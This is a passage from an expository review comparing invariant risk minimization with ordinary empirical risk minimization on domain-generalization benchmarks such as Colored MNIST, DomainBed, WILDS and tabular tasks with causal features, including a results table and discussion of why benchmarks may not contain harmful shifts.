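This is a straight line in β, so accuracy in two test environments determines accuracy in all the others, apart from sampling error. IRM-Game had the lowest average accuracy of the three, 65.7%, and the largest difference between its best and worst environments, 8.8 points. Since it was the most accurate at β = 0.9, its line must slope upwards, from about 62% at β = 0.1 to about 70% at β = 0.9. IRM-Game had therefore learned to predict the opposite of the label that colour suggested in training, which raised its accuracy in the single reversed environment. Choosing hyperparameters by accuracy in that environment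 favours the same mistake. The difference between best and worst environments was 3.4 points for IRMv1 and 90.7 for ERM.

### From coloured digits to other data

The experimenters chose how badly ERM would fail on Colored MNIST. Zhang and colleagues built a similar test from the CelebA portraits, with smiling as the label and hair colour as the misleading feature. ERM's accuracy differed by only 10.7 points between its best and worst environments, so it relied on hair colour much less than on digit colour. ERM averaged 72.4%, IRMv1 72.5% and the best method, Zhang and colleagues' own, 73.4%. When ERM does not rely heavily on the misleading feature, an invariance penalty has little to correct, even though the experimenters controlled the correlation in the same way.

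Colored MNIST also cannot test the main nonlinear counterexample, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which requires many environmental features that take new values in the test environment. Colored MNIST has only one such feature, and both of its values occur in every environment. IRMv1's success there is therefore not evidence against the counterexample. Its failures with wide networks or few images come from memorizing the training set, so they don't support the counterexample either. A direct test would need dozens of varying features and a test environment far from the training ones, and none of the network experiments described here includes both.

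## Tests on natural distribution shifts

Researchers who build a data set decide how its environments differ, but when they collect data from several hospitals, cameras or countries, they usually do not know which features are invariant, or whether any are. They call the study of such collections domain generalization, where "domain" means environment.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for this problem, but they had tested them on different data sets and networks, and some did not report how they chose hyperparameters. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed to test all algorithms under the same conditions.

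The first release compared nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, on seven image data sets. Two were Colored MNIST and MNIST with rotated digits. In the other five, the environments were photograph collections (VLCS), visual styles (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet) or four of the wildlife camera sites that Beery and colleagues studied. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. Every algorithm used the same network, a ResNet-50 for the natural images, and the same random cropping, flipping and recolouring. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

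Choosing among the 20 settings is hard without data from the test environment. DomainBed compares three rules:

- Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on examples held back from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and choose the setting with the highest average accuracy on the omitted ones.
- Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on examples held back from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, since it uses data that a practitioner would not have.

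The table shows test accuracy, averaged over the held-out environments, for models selected by validation on the training environments and for models selected by an oracle. The last row is a simple average of the five natural data sets.

| Data set | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
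| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| All seven | 67.0% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Five natural | 63.8% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

When the researchers chose settings by leaving out training environments, ERM averaged 63.8% accuracy and IRM 62.9% over all seven data sets. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing settings.

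IRM's small lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the natural data sets it trails ERM by about two points. With training validation, most of its deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other four natural data sets, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other on average. IRM did not fall behind on DomainNet when Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to frozen features, so the penalty may have interfered with feature learning there.

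ERM also beat the best previously published results for any method, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, which mattered more than the choice of objective.

The kind of shift helps explain why. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every data set except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to their labels, since a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. This is covariate shift, under which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues found no advantage for IRM. The invariance constraint may also have little effect on such data, because a network can easily give photographs and sketches separate feature values.

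DomainBed's results also depend on its starting point, a network pre-trained on millions of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this pre-training may leak information about the test environment. They recommend pre-training without labels and using several test environments.

### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of data sets from practical applications, including wildlife monitoring, satellite imagery and the detection of tumours in tissue slides. Most of the data sets have validation environments that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, so a user can tune a method on unfamiliar environments without touching the test data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the ten WILDS data sets show that large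 performance gaps persist on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

Enforcing invariance can also make representations worse. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the errors of these algorithms into components. On Camelyon17, a data set of tissue slides, they found that making representations invariant across the training hospitals lowered the quality of those representations on slides from unseen hospitals. The largest source of error varied with the method, data set, penalty strength and length of training, so no single fix would help in every case.

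### Causal features in tabular data

People can judge which columns of a table influence the label because the columns have meanings, whereas nobody can list the invariant features of a photograph. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) made these judgments for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences the feature. A larger "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly but not certainly influence the label, or whose influence may run both ways.

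In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking were causal, and obesity and diet were arguably causal. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes. The environments were racial groups.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, allowing for error bars. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The causal models' accuracy dropped less than that of the full models in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal models predicted the most common label.

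In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the label, adding those features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new environments, although in two of the tasks the effects alone did extremely poorly there.

Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had enough training environments for invariance methods. IRM and four related methods never outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned no variables in five of the six tasks on which they ran it, which is consistent with its conservative behavior in earlier experiments.

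Nastl and Hardt say that these findings do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Causal features guarantee the lowest worst-case loss under arbitrarily large interventions, whereas a new state or hospital may differ only moderately. In the earlier example based on the model of Sola and colleagues, ordinary regression beats a predictor that uses only the cause until the variance of the shift reaches 4, twice its value in the shifted training environment. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features also did best only when the shift was strong.

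The guarantee also requires the data to include every direct cause. For two intensive-care tasks, the causal selection kept 5 of 7,491 features, so it probably missed important causes. The arguably causal selection kept 1,445, including some that the label may influence. The study therefore compares plausible human selections with the full set of features, and does not measure how well the true invariant predictor would do.

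Nastl and Hardt also offer a simple explanation for the success of ordinary models. If environments only reweight the same population, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. Suppose 60% of people with the same feature values have label 1. If people with label 0 count double in a new environment, the share with label 1 falls to 43%, and the best prediction changes from 1 to 0.

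One task was an exception to the general pattern, but it did not favour causal features. The task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments, even though that skill almost certainly influences the answer.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Invariance methods are meant to keep models from relying on features that help in training and hurt elsewhere. Models that rely more on such a feature should have higher accuracy in the training environments and lower accuracy in new ones. On most benchmarks, however, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

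In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on environmental features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these data sets cannot test robustness to environmental features. On this view, ERM does well on them because they do not penalize reliance on those features.

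Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the missing kind of shift with chest X-rays. Images of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. The tube is an effect of the label, like the colour in the original Colored MNIST.

Accuracy on the line is weaker evidence if all the models rely on the environmental feature, such as the background, to about the same degree. If the models differed only in how well they recognize shapes, their accuracy under the shift would still rise with their in-distribution accuracy, even if relying on the background hurt all of them.

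Averaging over a whole test set can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The groups they found had coherent content and sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Any such search will pick out some examples by chance, so the evidence is the size and coherence of the groups. These benchmarks may therefore contain the relevant shift, mixed with examples on which the spurious features help.

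*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks by the kind of shift they contain. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have a few environmental signals that shift strongly, which favours methods that compare averages or use group labels. The subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed can weaken the conditions under which the paper expects removing spurious correlations to be tractable. The large gains on Waterbirds from subspace recovery and balanced last-layer retraining are consistent with this distinction.

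The dispute is partly about how common harmful shifts are. Researchers who select benchmarks on which higher accuracy in the training domain goes with lower accuracy elsewhere learn how methods perform under such shifts, but not how often the shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to proponents of causal methods to supply real data sets where these methods succeed. They name two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

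### What a null result can settle

IRM and ERM may tie on natural data for many reasons. Perhaps no feature's relation to the label changed across environments, or there were too few environments to reveal a change. The network may have fitted its training set so well that the penalty vanished, the wrong features may have passed the scalar test, or training may have stopped short of the global optimum. The theorems assume that none of these problems occur, and benchmark studies rarely check for them, so a tie does not refute the theorems.

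Even if IRM outperformed ERM, that would not confirm the invariance-based theory. On frozen features, IRM's advantage came mainly from giving every environment equal weight, which has nothing to do with invariance.

The null results give practitioners with three to five training environments and no data from the target domain little reason to expect IRM to beat well-tuned ERM on shifts like those in DomainBed.

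The assumption that an invariant relation exists can be false. In Nastl and Hardt's example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Even perfect knowledge of the causes would not give a predictor equally good in both states. On several image benchmarks, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier with target labels and found that one last layer can do well in all the environments, so the lack of a shared solution is unlikely to explain the tie there.

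### Too few training environments

DomainBed's data sets have three to six environments each, including the one held out for testing. With three training environments, the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues covers at most two environmental features. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) attributes the DomainBed results to this shortage of training environments. It also lists seven WILDS data sets, six with 5 to 323 environments and one, a collection of molecules, with 120,084.

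Their theorem assumes that environments are random draws from a common source and that the learner has unlimited data from each. For every learning algorithm there is a problem on which its average error exceeds the best possible by at least

c · min( (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) ),

where c is a constant, m is the number of possible inputs, and h, between 0 and 1, measures how far the random bits that define each environment are from a fair coin flip. If h is close to zero, halving the excess error requires four times as many environments. More examples from the same environments do not help.

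The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. It concerns average error over environments, not error in the worst environment, and it describes the hardest problems, which need not contain a useful invariant feature. Problems with such a feature can need far fewer environments. For example, the best invariance methods succeed on Colored MNIST with two environments.

Wang, Wu and Zhang trained nine algorithms, with default hyperparameters, on up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST. As the number of environments rose from 4 to 192, ERM's test accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.4% and IRM's from 55.0% to 72.9%. The best possible accuracy using shape alone is 75%. But for each environment, they drew the rate at which colour disagrees with the label uniformly between 0 and 1. With many environments, the correlation between colour and label averages out to about zero in the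 pooled data, so colour does little to help ERM predict the label. More environments helped because they balanced the data, and IRM stayed behind ERM throughout. The paper did not vary the number of environments in any natural data set.

Other explanations involve more than the number of environments. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) attributes differences in performance to model complexity, and recommends ERM with regularization, tuned by leaving out one environment at a time. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that requiring sufficient and diverse training environments is impractical, and therefore gives a weak guarantee. It proves that altered copies of the training data can replace the missing environments if the supports of the invariant features overlap and the learner has every transformation that leaves those features unchanged.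 Recolouring images is one such transformation when colour is irrelevant, which may partly explain why DomainBed's image alterations helped ERM. But nobody has a full list of these transformations for natural photographs, and compiling one would require knowing the invariant features.

### Large pretrained models

Enough varied training data could make the shortage matter less, because fewer environments would then be new. CLIP is robust to many changes of style, but its training images came from the web and already included many styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this matters by dividing LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and training CLIP models on one kind or on mixtures of both.

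The performance of models trained on only one kind of image dropped to about that of models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Much of CLIP's performance on a style therefore comes from having seen that style, and the researchers conclude that domain generalization remains unsolved even with very large data sets. This is compatible with the evidence cited in *Feature Contamination*, which comes from removing only the training images most similar to the test images and so leaves others in the same style.

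Sketches and paintings may not be out of distribution for CLIP, because web-scale training sets risk including the test environments, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns. If so, a high score on PACS or DomainNet comes from a situation closer to the one in which Arjovsky conceded that ERM is nearly the best available method.

Broad pre-training does not remove misleading correlations from the smaller data set later used to train a classifier. In the Waterbirds experiments on frozen CLIP features, for example, an ordinary linear classifier was right only about half the time on the worst group. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and that some critical uses need more robustness than such training provides.
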